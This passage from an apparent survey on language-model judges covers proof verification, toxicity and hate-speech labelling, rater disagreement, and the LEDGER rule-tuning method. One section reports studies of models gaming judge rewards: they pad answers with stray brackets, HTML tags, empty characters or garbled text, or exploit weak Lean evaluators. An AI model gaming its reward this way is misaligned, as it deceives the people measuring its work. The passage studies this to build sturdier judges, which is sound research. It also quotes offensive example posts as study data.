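The Lean labels also reflect a convention about what counts as an error. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 flagged steps from each of the two largest classes of mathematical error and judged 13 in each class to be sound. These were probably flagged because the Lean code had failed for technical reasons. The judge may therefore learn to reject steps that a mathematician would accept. Human step labels worked better than Lean labels on ProcessBench, where a missing justification counts as an error only if it makes the solution invalid. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect that the different conventions explain this, but they haven't tested it.

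Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a judge earns full reward for marking a flawed proof as wrong even if the error it describes doesn't exist. They therefore trained a second judge to check whether the reported errors were real, and multiplied the first judge's reward by the second's rating. The average quality of the first judge's explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. The second judge also supplied those quality ratings, so they may make the method look better than it is.

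Kong and colleagues likewise rewarded a judge for agreeing with the experts' account of the errors. They ran it eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs did. The whole system outscored GPT-5.5 at its highest effort. Repeated runs find more errors but also reject more sound proofs. If a single run finds a subtle flaw 40% of the time and wrongly rejects 5% of sound proofs, eight independent runs would find the flaw 98% of the time but reject 34% of sound proofs.

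All of these gains came from changing a model's weights, so they are only indirect evidence for the kind of prompt tuning that Sarmah and colleagues proposed. Jang and Silavong tested prompt tuning in mathematics, but with too little data to be conclusive.

### When the verdict becomes a reward

Developers also use judges to train other models, by rewarding a model for outputs that the judge accepts. The share it accepts is

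$$cH+(1-c)F$$

where $c$ is the share of the model's outputs that are correct. The model can raise this share by being correct more often, or by finding mistakes that the judge doesn't catch. Suppose 30% of its proofs are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of flawed ones. It then accepts 34% overall. If the model learns a trick that gets 74% of its flawed proofs accepted, the judge accepts 79%, though the proofs are no better.

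*Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) trained a model to write Lean proofs, using quick learned evaluators in place of some of Lean's own checks. After 250 training steps, one weak evaluator accepted 74.1% of the proofs that Lean would reject, and another accepted 99.6%. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model solving school mathematics problems raised its score from a small judge by adding stray brackets and HTML tags. Its real accuracy peaked early. Penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point prevented most of this.

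The tricks can look more legitimate than stray brackets. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a model trained on scores from a judge that evaluates reasoning steps. When researchers rephrased the model's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared.

Improving a judge's agreement with labels doesn't guarantee a safer reward. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied judges that compare a model's final answer with a known one, which is much easier than checking a proof. Fine-tuning a small judge on labelled examples improved its precision and recall on a fixed test. But the model trained with the fine-tuned judge averaged 55.6% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% when trained with the original judge. Fine-tuned judges were often easier to fool, for example with empty characters or garbled text. A fixed test set contains few such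 outputs, but training pushes a model towards them because they earn reward.

A stronger judge helps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weaker judge, which agreed with a reference panel of models 76% to 82% of the time, or a stronger one, which agreed 92% of the time. Under the weaker judge, rewards rose sharply, while the panel's scores improved much less and levelled off. On a separate medical benchmark, the model later lost a quarter of its gain. Under the stronger judge, it kept improving, though the judge still gave credit where the panel did not.

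Hard problems are a particular risk, because a model that can't yet solve a problem produces only flawed proofs, and every one the judge accepts rewards an error. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs of two very hard Olympiad problems, all with critical errors. It accepted seven, so its accuracy was 85%, but all the rewards would have gone to wrong proofs. Neither a reference solution nor a majority vote fixed this.

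Training a model on a judge's scores can work well if it is done carefully. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on scores from a judge that had a detailed marking scheme for each problem. The model's grades on two separate proof benchmarks rose along with the reward. Shao and colleagues used their judge to train a prover and kept retraining the judge on new proofs that were hard to check. Human experts then graded the prover's best work and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

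## Toxicity: a verdict on which people differ

Most research defines toxicity broadly. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) call a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people want to leave the discussion. This definition depends on how readers react, so two readers can apply it correctly and reach different verdicts.

Hate speech is narrower because it attacks people for belonging to a group. The judge prompt in *Noisy but Valid* (2026) requires a target defined by race, religion, disability or a similar trait, and excludes swearing and personal attacks that have no such target. A text can be offensive without being hate speech, and *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) gives the example of a tweet in which a man announces his new apartment and calls his readers "bitch". Profanity is a matter of vocabulary and can be harmless,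 as when someone swears about a mosquito bite and insults nobody. Harmful instructions are a separate problem. A polite explanation of how to poison a neighbour is dangerous, but a toxicity judge should pass it and leave it to a different judge.

People don't distinguish between these terms. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked roughly 225 people what they look for when deciding whether a post is "toxic", "hateful" or "offensive". Each person got only one of the three words. For "toxic", about 60% mentioned insults, a third attacks on identity and a fifth profanity. Around 10% looked for off-topic or unconstructive comments, which nobody mentioned for "hateful".

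### Three hard cases

Suppose someone greets a friend with a slur that their own group has reclaimed. It isn't hateful, so it isn't hate speech, but a stranger might still find it offensive. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had people rate posts in African American English, some of which contained a reclaimed slur. More conservative raters scored the posts with the slur as significantly more racist. The right verdict depends on who is talking to whom, which is often not clear from the text of a post.

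The complaint "My manager called me a worthless idiot in front of everyone" contains an insult only because the writer is reporting one. Under a toxicity policy in *Jagged Judges* (2026), academic discussion and quotation for analysis aren't inherently toxic. A complaint isn't quite analysis, though, so a judge that applies the policy literally could still flag it.

The third case is a polite statement that demeans a group. Sap and colleagues included the post "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference." It has no rude words, and a definition that requires an intent to humiliate might not count it as toxic. The policy in *Jagged Judges* does, because it covers seemingly neutral statements that marginalise a group. Raters tended to find such posts offensive. On a five-point scale, white raters gave the five anti-Black posts an average of 3.59 and Black raters 3.85.

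### What the rest of the conversation adds

For toxicity, the judge's input often lacks something the verdict depends on, contrary to the first premise of the extension. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Keep the hell out", which looks hostile until you learn that the previous comment asked for the title of "that 'hell out' movie". Xenos and colleagues had new raters judge 10,000 news-site comments with the previous comment in view, after other people had rated them without context. The share of raters who found a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6%, though some of these changes occurred only because the raters were different. When Xenos and colleagues reduced the ratings to a yes or no, 5.3% of the labels changed.

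Pavlopoulos and colleagues had found a similar figure in a smaller experiment with 250 comments from Wikipedia discussions, where context changed 13 labels, or 5.2%. The percentage is small because very few of the comments were toxic. Raters without context labelled 11 comments toxic and raters with context labelled 16, but only 7 comments were on both lists. The label therefore changed for 13 of the 20 comments that either group considered toxic. With three ratings per comment, chance probably accounts for part of this too.

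In the Wikipedia experiment, context made comments look toxic more often than it made them look non-toxic (9 labels against 4), while in the news comments it mostly made them look less toxic. These effects are opposite, although Xenos and colleagues describe their result as consistent with the earlier one. A developer therefore can't correct for missing context by making the judge stricter or more lenient.

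Showing the judge the conversation may not fix the problem, because the judge may not use it well. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) compared language models with crowd raters on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that the crowd considered acceptable, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single crowd rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not when "they" replaced "you".

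This judging bias can produce a false finding about how people behave online. Replies deep in a thread address someone more often, so Haiku's verdicts show toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the crowd's labels show it falling by 0.12 points. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed about two thirds of the false trend, but showing Haiku the previous comment made it steeper. The crowd hadn't seen the previous comment, so its labels are a slightly unfair benchmark for that last test.

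Measuring agreement with the labels didn't reveal the problem. On a sample of the comments, with both models set to flag as many as the crowd did, Haiku agreed with the labels more than Google's Gemma did (a kappa of 0.31 versus 0.26). Yet Haiku still reported the false rise, while Gemma reported a slight fall, as the crowd did.

### Why raters disagree

The second premise was that each item has one right label that careful people agree on. Before giving up on it, a developer should find out why the raters disagree. Someone may have clicked the wrong button. The post may be missing its context, so that each rater guesses at the meaning. The guideline may not say whether swearing counts. Or the raters may have understood both the post and the guideline but have different views about what is acceptable. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* calls missing context ambiguity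 and a poorly defined concept vagueness. More careful raters would fix the wrong clicks, and a clearer guideline would fix the vagueness, but neither would resolve a disagreement about what is acceptable.

One way to tell the causes apart is to review the disagreements by hand. In *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators sorted their disagreements into errors, cases where both answers were correct, disagreements that resulted from an earlier one, and cases they couldn't place in any of these groups.

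Another way is to change the guideline. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups and gave them the same 200 tweets. The first group said whether they personally felt that a tweet was hateful. The second decided whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition.

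| Instructions | Average agreement (%) | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.9 | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7 | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5 | 0.15 |

People were assigned to the groups at random, so carelessness can't explain these differences. The guidelines also didn't raise agreement by pushing nearly everything into one category. The agreement rates and kappas imply that the rarer label made up about 17% of ratings in the group with guidelines and about 20% in the other two. People can evidently apply a shared standard to hateful language about as consistently as the *HaluEval* labellers did to hallucinations. But a short definition isn't enough to give them that standard, and many judge prompts contain little more than a short definition.

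*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) cites research on German hate speech in which annotators' agreement stayed low despite detailed guidelines.

The form on which people record their verdicts can also create disagreement. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that a rater may find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable and pick one only because the form requires it. They use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where an item has more than one reasonable rating. If people tend to choose "not toxic" in such cases and an LLM judge tends to choose "toxic", their verdicts will differ even if they interpret the post identically.

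### How verdicts vary with the rater

Kumar and colleagues ran the largest of these studies of raters, with 17,280 people in the United States and 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment, and they didn't all give the same rating on 85% of the comments. That figure overstates how contested ordinary comments are, because the researchers deliberately oversampled comments that people were likely to disagree about. They also used a five-point scale, so one rating of "slightly toxic" and another of "moderately toxic" counted as a disagreement.

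With other traits held constant, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ raters as for others. If 30% of other raters would flag a comment, about 41% of LGBTQ+ raters would. The odds were 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it not important, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content. People who had only witnessed such content were less likely to flag a comment, perhaps because they had got used to it. Differences between liberals and conservatives were negligible overall.

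Politics mattered much more once Sap and colleagues separated the kinds of post. They had 641 people rate 15 posts, of which five were anti-Black, five contained harmless swearing and five were in African American English. Conservatives found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did (a correlation of −0.37) but the swearing more offensive (0.17). In a mixture of posts, these tendencies would partly cancel out. Beliefs predicted ratings better than demographic traits did. Scores on a scale of racist beliefs correlated at −0.51 with offensiveness ratings of the anti-Black posts, accounting for about a quarter of the variation. Black and white raters didn't differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English.

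So the choice of raters partly determines what a tuned judge learns. An untuned judge isn't neutral either. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* cites studies in which a model's hate-speech labels shifted when the prompt mentioned a political party, a place or a persona.

### What a majority label hides

Most datasets reduce the ratings of each post to a single label by majority vote. Suppose a developer has 100 posts. On 50 of them, 60% of raters say "toxic", and on the other 50, 20% do.

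| Posts | Raters who say "toxic" (%) | Majority label | Agreement of the majority label with a random rater (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 60 | Toxic | 60 |
| Other 50 | 20 | Not toxic | 80 |
| All 100 | 40 | Toxic for 50 posts | 70 |

The majority label is toxic for 50% of the posts, but the average rater would call only 40% of them toxic. A judge that matches every majority label has 100% accuracy but agrees with a randomly drawn rater only 70% of the time, which is the highest agreement possible for a judge that gives one verdict per post.

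Two randomly drawn raters agree with each other even less. They give the same verdict on 52% of the first 50 posts ($0.6^2+0.4^2$) and on 68% of the others, for an average of 60%. The judge's agreement with people is therefore ten points higher than people's agreement with one another, but only because it always gives the more popular verdict, not because it recognizes toxicity better than they do. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a related finding, that the correlation between judges and people can look artificially high when the people are uncertain.

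Majority labels can also exaggerate change. Suppose a new version of the model produced slightly milder posts, and the share of raters who objected to each of the first 50 fell from 60% to 45%. The majority rate would fall from 50% to zero, while the average rater's rate would fall only from 40% to 32.5%.

This choice also affects research results. Yue asked whether toxic comments attract toxic replies. When labels were based on all of a comment's raters, a reply to a toxic comment was 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as a reply to an acceptable one. With one rater per comment, the ratio was 1.63.

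An optimiser that counts matches with majority labels gives a post that split raters 51 to 49 the same weight as one that every rater called toxic. It may revise the prompt just to match the labels on a few closely split posts, even though different raters could have reversed those labels.

### Using a written policy as the standard

A developer with a policy to enforce can let its rules define the right answer. Röttger and colleagues call this prescriptive annotation, as opposed to descriptive annotation, which records what raters personally think. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) uses descriptive instructions, which state that there are no right or wrong answers. When a policy defines the right answer, a disagreement means that someone misapplied a rule or that the rule is unclear, and the developer can fix either. A policy also suits prompt tuning, because an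 optimiser can add missing rules to the prompt.

But someone has to set the policy, and Röttger and colleagues warn that this process can ignore the people most affected by the abuse. Policies also can't cover every case. Facebook's moderators had about 300 pages of guidelines, and even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. According to research reviewed by Chehbouni and colleagues, LLM judges often apply a different interpretation of a criterion from the one in the prompt. Tuning might correct this where the labels reveal it.

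A policy also changes what the reported rate means. Under the hate-speech prompt in *Noisy but Valid*, a model that viciously insults individual users could correctly get a rate of zero, but the developer would learn nothing from that rate about how users feel. Policy labels are the right choice for enforcing rules, while personal ratings are better for finding out how people experience a model's replies. Röttger and colleagues' main complaint is that many datasets take neither approach, because they give raters a vague definition and then treat the majority's personal views as the truth.

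### Predicting the spread of ratings

A judge could estimate the share of raters who would call a post toxic, instead of answering yes or no. In the example above, its estimates would be 60% for the first 50 posts and 20% for the others, for an average of 40%. The developer could still apply a cut-off to these estimates. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) suggests scores of this kind. Xenos and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on the share of raters detected toxicity better than models trained on majority labels. To tune such a judge, the developer would replace the share of matches with a metric such as the squared difference between the predicted and actual shares.

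Estimating the share of people who would call a post toxic takes many raters. If 60% of a population would call it toxic, a majority of a five-person panel will say "not toxic" 32% of the time. Kumar and colleagues chose five ratings because, in a pilot, the average of five was close to the average of ten for 78% of comments. But the ten ratings included the first five, so this comparison makes five look better than it is. Röttger and colleagues say a representative picture requires dozens or even hundreds of raters per post.

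The spread also mixes all the causes of disagreement. If a tenth of ratings are random clicks, a post that nobody objects to will appear to offend 5% of people. A judge that predicted the ratings perfectly would also predict those clicks.

### Separate judges for separate groups

Suppose the raters in the worked example come from two groups of equal size. On the first 50 posts, 90% of group A and 30% of group B say "toxic". On the other 50, 30% of A and 10% of B do. Across both groups, the shares are still 60% for the first set and 20% for the second, but the average member of A calls 60% of all the posts toxic and the average member of B only 20%. The pooled figure of 40% describes neither group, so a developer might prefer to tune a separate judge for each.

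Kumar and colleagues tried a simple version of this with Perspective, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity, by adjusting the score above which a comment counts as toxic. Setting a cut-off for each demographic group improved accuracy by 22% on average, and setting one for each person improved it by 86%. Each person rated only 20 comments, so the individual cut-offs are based on little data. Still, the gap suggests that people within a demographic group differ a great deal, and that a judge built for "women" or "conservatives" would misrepresent many of them. Grouping people by belief might work better, given what Sap and colleagues found, but a developer would have to decide whether raters with racist beliefs should get a judge that reflects those beliefs.

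Separate judges suit a filter that each user can set, but they don't help a company decide whether a reply is acceptable for everyone, because the company still has to combine their verdicts.

### Accepting more than one answer

Guerdan and colleagues keep raters' disagreement in the labels. Raters tick every answer they consider reasonable, so someone in doubt can tick both "toxic" and "not toxic". The developer then chooses a threshold, $\tau$, and a post counts as toxic if at least that share of raters ticked "toxic". To choose a judge, the developer compares each candidate's answers with the shares of raters who ticked each option. In tests on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models, the usual method of forcing one answer sometimes selected a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen by this method. In one comparison, described in notes Guerdan published with the software,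 the usual method ranked the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, fourth.

Ticking several answers may take raters longer when there are many options, though with only two it may be quicker than struggling to choose one. Existing datasets rarely include multiple-answer ratings, but the same notes estimate that about 100 items rated both ways are enough to convert the rest with reasonable accuracy.

A more serious difficulty is that a judge's measured agreement with the raters depends heavily on the raters who were in doubt. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), tested judges on the same collection of news comments that Yue used. Each rater had given only one answer, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how many of those who didn't choose "toxic" would also have accepted it as a reasonable answer. If none would have, Claude 3.5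 Sonnet made the same decision as the raters on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. If 40% would have, the figures were 42% for Sonnet and 100% for Mistral Small.

Mistral Small's scores look like those of a judge that flags every comment. With that 40% assumption and a threshold of one half, a comment counts as toxic if at least one in six raters calls it toxic, since $\tfrac16+0.4\times\tfrac56=\tfrac12$. If every comment in the sample meets that condition, a judge that flags them all gets excellent scores.

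The same thing can happen in the worked example. If half of the raters who said "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", then 80% accept it for the first 50 posts and 60% for the others. With a threshold of one half, all 100 posts count as toxic. The same people's views of the same posts have produced rates of 40%, 50% and 100%. Guerdan and colleagues treat the threshold as a policy decision, so a developer who adopts their method still has to decide what share of raters must accept "toxic" for a post to count as toxic.

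## Tuned toxicity judges and their errors on posts about minority groups

Toxicity classifiers have long flagged harmless posts by or about minority groups. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, recount the early research. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues showed that a classifier can treat identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim" as signs of toxicity if they appear too often in its abusive training examples. In 2019, Sap, Card and colleagues found that models trained on popular hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. The labels were partly at fault, because annotators called fewer of these tweets offensive once they knew the likely dialect. Davidson and colleagues found the same bias that year in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

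The usual measure of this fault is the subgroup false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless posts mentioning a group that the judge flags as toxic. If a judge flags 10 of 50 harmless posts about Muslims, its rate for that group is 20%. In a test set of 1,000 posts, those ten errors would lower accuracy by only one percentage point, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would hardly notice them.

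Some classifiers with this fault are still widely used. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that one of them, toxic-bert, rated text in African American English 1.8 times as toxic on average as text in standard American English.

### What current models get wrong

Current language models seldom flag a sentence just because it names a group. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four recent models on HateCheck, a public set of short test sentences. They used 421 templates, each filled in for seven groups so that only the group's name changes. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, partly because 8 of its 13 errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On identical templates, the model's excess error for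 Black people was 3.6 percentage points, and nearly all the other gaps in false alarms disappeared.

The models were less consistent across groups when statements were actually hateful. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 called "I really can't stand women like you" a personal dislike, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. All four models had a balanced accuracy above 0.95 on HateCheck, so their overall scores did not reveal these differences.

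Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The gap for women didn't shrink significantly in any model, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. The definition omits immigration status, and Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. A sensible-looking change to a prompt can increase errors about one group without correcting errors about another.

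Toxicity judges still have trouble with reclaimed slurs. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, gave 300 posts containing slurs to four general-purpose models and four systems built for moderation. None reliably agreed with members of the groups concerned, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The models were fairly old (GPT-4o was one), so newer ones may do better.

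The labels also limit how well any judge could do on these posts. The posts come from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), which found that people within each group disagreed a great deal. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word, so the systems did worst on the n-word, where the labels were least reliable. The annotators also assumed that the author belonged to the group, while the models' basic prompt did not include this context.

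GPT-5-mini, a recent model, still raised many false alarms on longer texts. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026), it labeled about 7,800 texts that language models had written about 34 identity groups. By the paper's counts, it labeled 748 harmless texts as hateful, about 18% of the harmless texts, and 270 hateful texts as harmless. Its F1 for hate was 0.96 on texts about Christians, but 0.75 on texts about Asian people and 0.76 on texts about Black people. F1 combines false alarms with misses, so these scores don't show which error caused the gap.

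### How LEDGER learns rules

A developer could try to remove these errors by tuning the judge. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, introduced LEDGER, a method that leaves the written policy and the judge model unchanged and adds about ten learned rules to the prompt. For social media posts, the policy has three categories: hate speech, offensive and normal. Each rule has a verdict, a condition and a "do not apply when" clause. Within each section of the policy, the judge checks exceptions before violations. Without this order, a post in which friends greet each other with a reclaimed slur might match both an exception for friendly banter and a rule against slurs, and the judge would have no instruction on which to follow.

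LEDGER first runs the judge on the labelled training posts, giving it only the policy. If the judge calls too many posts hate speech, LEDGER reserves more rules for exceptions, and if the judge misses too much hate speech, it reserves more for violations. A stronger model then drafts three candidate sets of rules from the judge's errors and a sample of its correct judgments.

The judge labels the training posts again and cites the rule behind each verdict. This lets LEDGER give each rule its own record by comparing the new verdicts with the old ones. A rule can fix an error, preserve a correct verdict, break a correct verdict or leave an error in place. Here are the records of three of the ten rules from the main experiment:

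| Rule | Fixed | Preserved | Broken | Still wrong | Accuracy (%) | Fix precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity for emphasis, with no personal attack, is normal | 19 | 23 | 3 | 2 | 89.4 | 86.4 |
| Severe slurs used with malice are hate speech | 3 | 93 | 2 | 19 | 82.1 | 60.0 |
| Hostile or stereotyping remarks about a group, without severe slurs or dehumanisation, are offensive | 16 | 14 | 8 | 25 | 47.6 | 66.7 |

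Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts among the posts for which the judge cited the rule. Fix precision is the share of changed verdicts that were fixed, or fixed/(fixed + broken). LEDGER locks a rule if both figures are at least 80% and the rule fixes more verdicts than it breaks without adding false positives on posts about the tracked groups. The profanity rule qualified, but the slur rule didn't because most of its accuracy came from posts that the judge had already classified correctly without it.

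LEDGER removes a rule if the judge never cites it, or if it breaks more verdicts than it fixes without reducing subgroup false positives. It keeps at least one rule for each category. The stronger model then receives the remaining rules, along with each rule's successes and failures, and rewrites its condition or its exclusion. This can happen over two or three rounds. The judge itself reports which rules it used, so the records may not always reflect the real cause of a verdict.

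To choose among complete sets of rules, LEDGER uses the score

$$U=\text{Macro-F1}-0.25\,\max(0,\ r-r_0-0.10)-0.25\,\max(0,\ w_0-w)$$

Here $r$ is the subgroup false-positive rate with the rules and $r_0$ is the rate with the policy alone, while $w$ and $w_0$ are the worst category's F1 scores with and without the rules. The subgroup rate can therefore rise by ten points without penalty. Beyond that, a one-point gain in macro-F1 offsets a further four-point rise. This protection is weak, though most optimisers have none.

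### Fewer false alarms on HateXplain

HateXplain is a collection of Twitter and Gab posts that people labelled with the three categories. Badhe and Tiwari used 480 posts for training, 200 for validation and 500 for testing. The judge was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote the rules. The rules raised macro-F1 from 58.88 to 68.35 and accuracy from 60.2% to 68.6%. They corrected 79 errors and created 37, a net gain far larger than chance would produce.

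The subgroup false-positive rate fell from 40.88% to 16.79%, or from 56 of 137 posts to 23. The counts in this table follow from the published percentages:

| Group mentioned | Posts not labelled hate speech | Called hate speech, policy alone | Called hate speech, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 23 | 14 | 8 |
| Islam | 19 | 11 | 4 |
| Homosexual | 29 | 9 | 0 |
| Jewish | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Women | 29 | 4 | 0 |
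| Refugee | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Arab | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Caucasian | 9 | 4 | 2 |

The last column adds up to 21, so the breakdown omits at least two of the 23 errors. For posts about Jewish people, the rate was still 63.6%. That figure comes from just 11 posts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 89%, but nothing suggests that the rules solved the problem for this group.

The 137 posts include some that people labelled offensive, so a "false positive" can be a nasty remark that the judge put one category too high. On the training posts, two rules corrected 22 subgroup false positives by moving posts from hate speech to offensive. The exception for reclaimed language corrected none. A platform that removes only hate speech would get the full benefit of those two rules, but one that also removes offensive posts would get less.

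The learned rules also narrow the policy, which classes content that demeans people for their gender or immigrant status as hate speech. They usually treat stereotyping remarks about migrants, and some "demeaning generalizations about gender roles", as only offensive. These rules may match the habits of HateXplain's annotators, but they could make a judge worse at recognising hate against women, which Wang and Song found some models already miss. Overall F1 for hate speech rose from 72.0 to 77.4, but Badhe and Tiwari don't break down the misses by group.

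Measuring only false positives can make a poor judge look fair. For comparison, Badhe and Tiwari had the stronger model write an unordered list of rules from the judge's errors, without testing them on posts the judge had right. This list had the lowest subgroup false positive rate, 7.3%, but F1 for hate speech fell to 57.7. Sabadin and colleagues found a similar effect across languages. The language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated if a developer reports only false positives.

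Another comparison shows that overall agreement reveals little about subgroups. When the stronger model rewrote all the rules in each round, the judge's accuracy was 68.4%, with one fewer post classified correctly than with LEDGER. Yet it called 38 of the 137 posts hate speech, compared with 23 for LEDGER.

With 480 HateXplain training posts, LEDGER's first draft of the rules scored best on validation, so the later rounds of locking, repairing and removing rules didn't contribute to its result. Those rounds did help when there were only 240 training posts, raising macro-F1 from 60.5 to 65.4 and lowering the subgroup rate from 35.8% to 21.2%.

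### More false alarms on Social Bias Frames

The same method raised the subgroup false-positive rate on Social Bias Frames, a set of social media posts labeled for offensiveness, the group a post targets and the stereotype it implies. On 350 test posts, the rate rose from 7.41% to 18.52%, although accuracy improved from 73.14% to 80.00% and macro-F1 from 69.49 to 73.65. The rules corrected 49 errors and created 25. Badhe and Tiwari mention the fall in the subgroup false-positive rate on HateXplain in their abstract, but not the rise on Social Bias Frames.

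The rate is based on 27 posts, so the judge went from two errors to five. A change of three posts could easily be chance. But Badhe and Tiwari tested six tuned versions of this judge, including the flat list and the whole rewrite, and all six made more than two such errors, with the worst making 12. The versions were tested on the same posts, so their results aren't independent evidence, but tuning probably does increase these errors.

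Tuning can make a judge more lenient or stricter, depending on the errors it starts with. On HateXplain, the judge called too many posts hate speech, so adding exceptions was the quickest way to increase agreement. On Social Bias Frames, missed hate speech outnumbered false alarms by about nine to one, because many posts imply a stereotype through a joke or a riddle. Adding violations was the quickest way to increase agreement there. One learned rule treats jokes that link a group with crime or inferiority as hate speech. A judge tuned to detect implied stereotypes will also flag some posts about minority groups that don't contain them.

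Tuning a toxicity judge only for overall agreement can increase its errors on harmless posts about minority groups. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 posts, of which 100 are harmless posts about a minority group, and wrongly flags 10 of those 100. A new rule catches 40 hateful posts that the judge had missed but also flags 15 more of the harmless ones. The net gain of 25 correct verdicts raises accuracy by 2.5 points, so the optimiser will keep the rule, even though the subgroup false-positive rate rises from 10% to 25%. If the judge had started out too strict, the same optimiser might have lowered the subgroup rate, but only because doing so raised overall agreement.

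LEDGER counts subgroup errors, but its ten-point allowance allowed most of the rise. When Badhe and Tiwari set the allowance to zero, the judge made four subgroup errors instead of five, and its macro-F1 was 68.96, slightly below that of the policy alone. The subgroup error rate still rose above its starting level, partly because LEDGER checks the rate on the training and validation posts, not the test posts.

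A developer can enforce a stricter limit only with enough posts. With 27 posts, each error moves the rate by 3.7 points. To measure a rate near 10% to within three points, a developer would need roughly 400 acceptable posts about the group, which is more than the whole Social Bias Frames test set contains.

### Transfer to other judge models

Badhe and Tiwari also gave the HateXplain rules to two judges not used in the tuning, and repeated the tuning with Claude Opus 5.5 writing the rules.

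| Judge | Rules written by | Macro-F1, policy alone | Macro-F1, with rules | Subgroup rate, policy alone (%) | Subgroup rate, with rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 Argon | 58.88 | 68.35 | 40.88 | 16.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.88 | 66.49 | 40.88 | 26.28 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Gemini 4 Argon | 58.34 | 64.97 | 48.91 | 33.58 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.34 | 64.05 | 48.91 | 28.47 |
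| GLM-5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 52.89 | 67.85 | 54.74 | 26.28 |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.89 | 64.85 | 54.74 | 32.85 |

The rules helped every judge. GLM-5.2 improved even more than the judge for which Argon had written the rules, probably because it started with the most false alarms. Gemma and GLM also flagged fewer posts about the groups as either hate speech or offensive when people had labelled the posts normal, with the share falling by 10 to 15 points.

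All three judges started out too strict on this dataset, so exceptions suited all of them. A judge that started out too lenient might miss more hate speech with the same rules. A developer who replaces the judge model should check whether the new model is too strict or too lenient before reusing old rules.

LEDGER worked best outside toxicity, on contract clauses that legal experts had labelled under European consumer law. It corrected 46 errors there and introduced only 9. People often disagree about what is toxic, which may be one reason why rules for toxicity turn more correct verdicts into errors.

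### Other tuned judges

Most methods for tuning toxicity and safety judges don't count errors by group at all. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, trained a judge by reinforcement learning on 167 safety policies from 19 different classification schemes. The reward for each verdict was

$$R=R_{\text{format}}\,(\alpha_1R_{\text{safety}}+\alpha_2R_{\text{category}})$$

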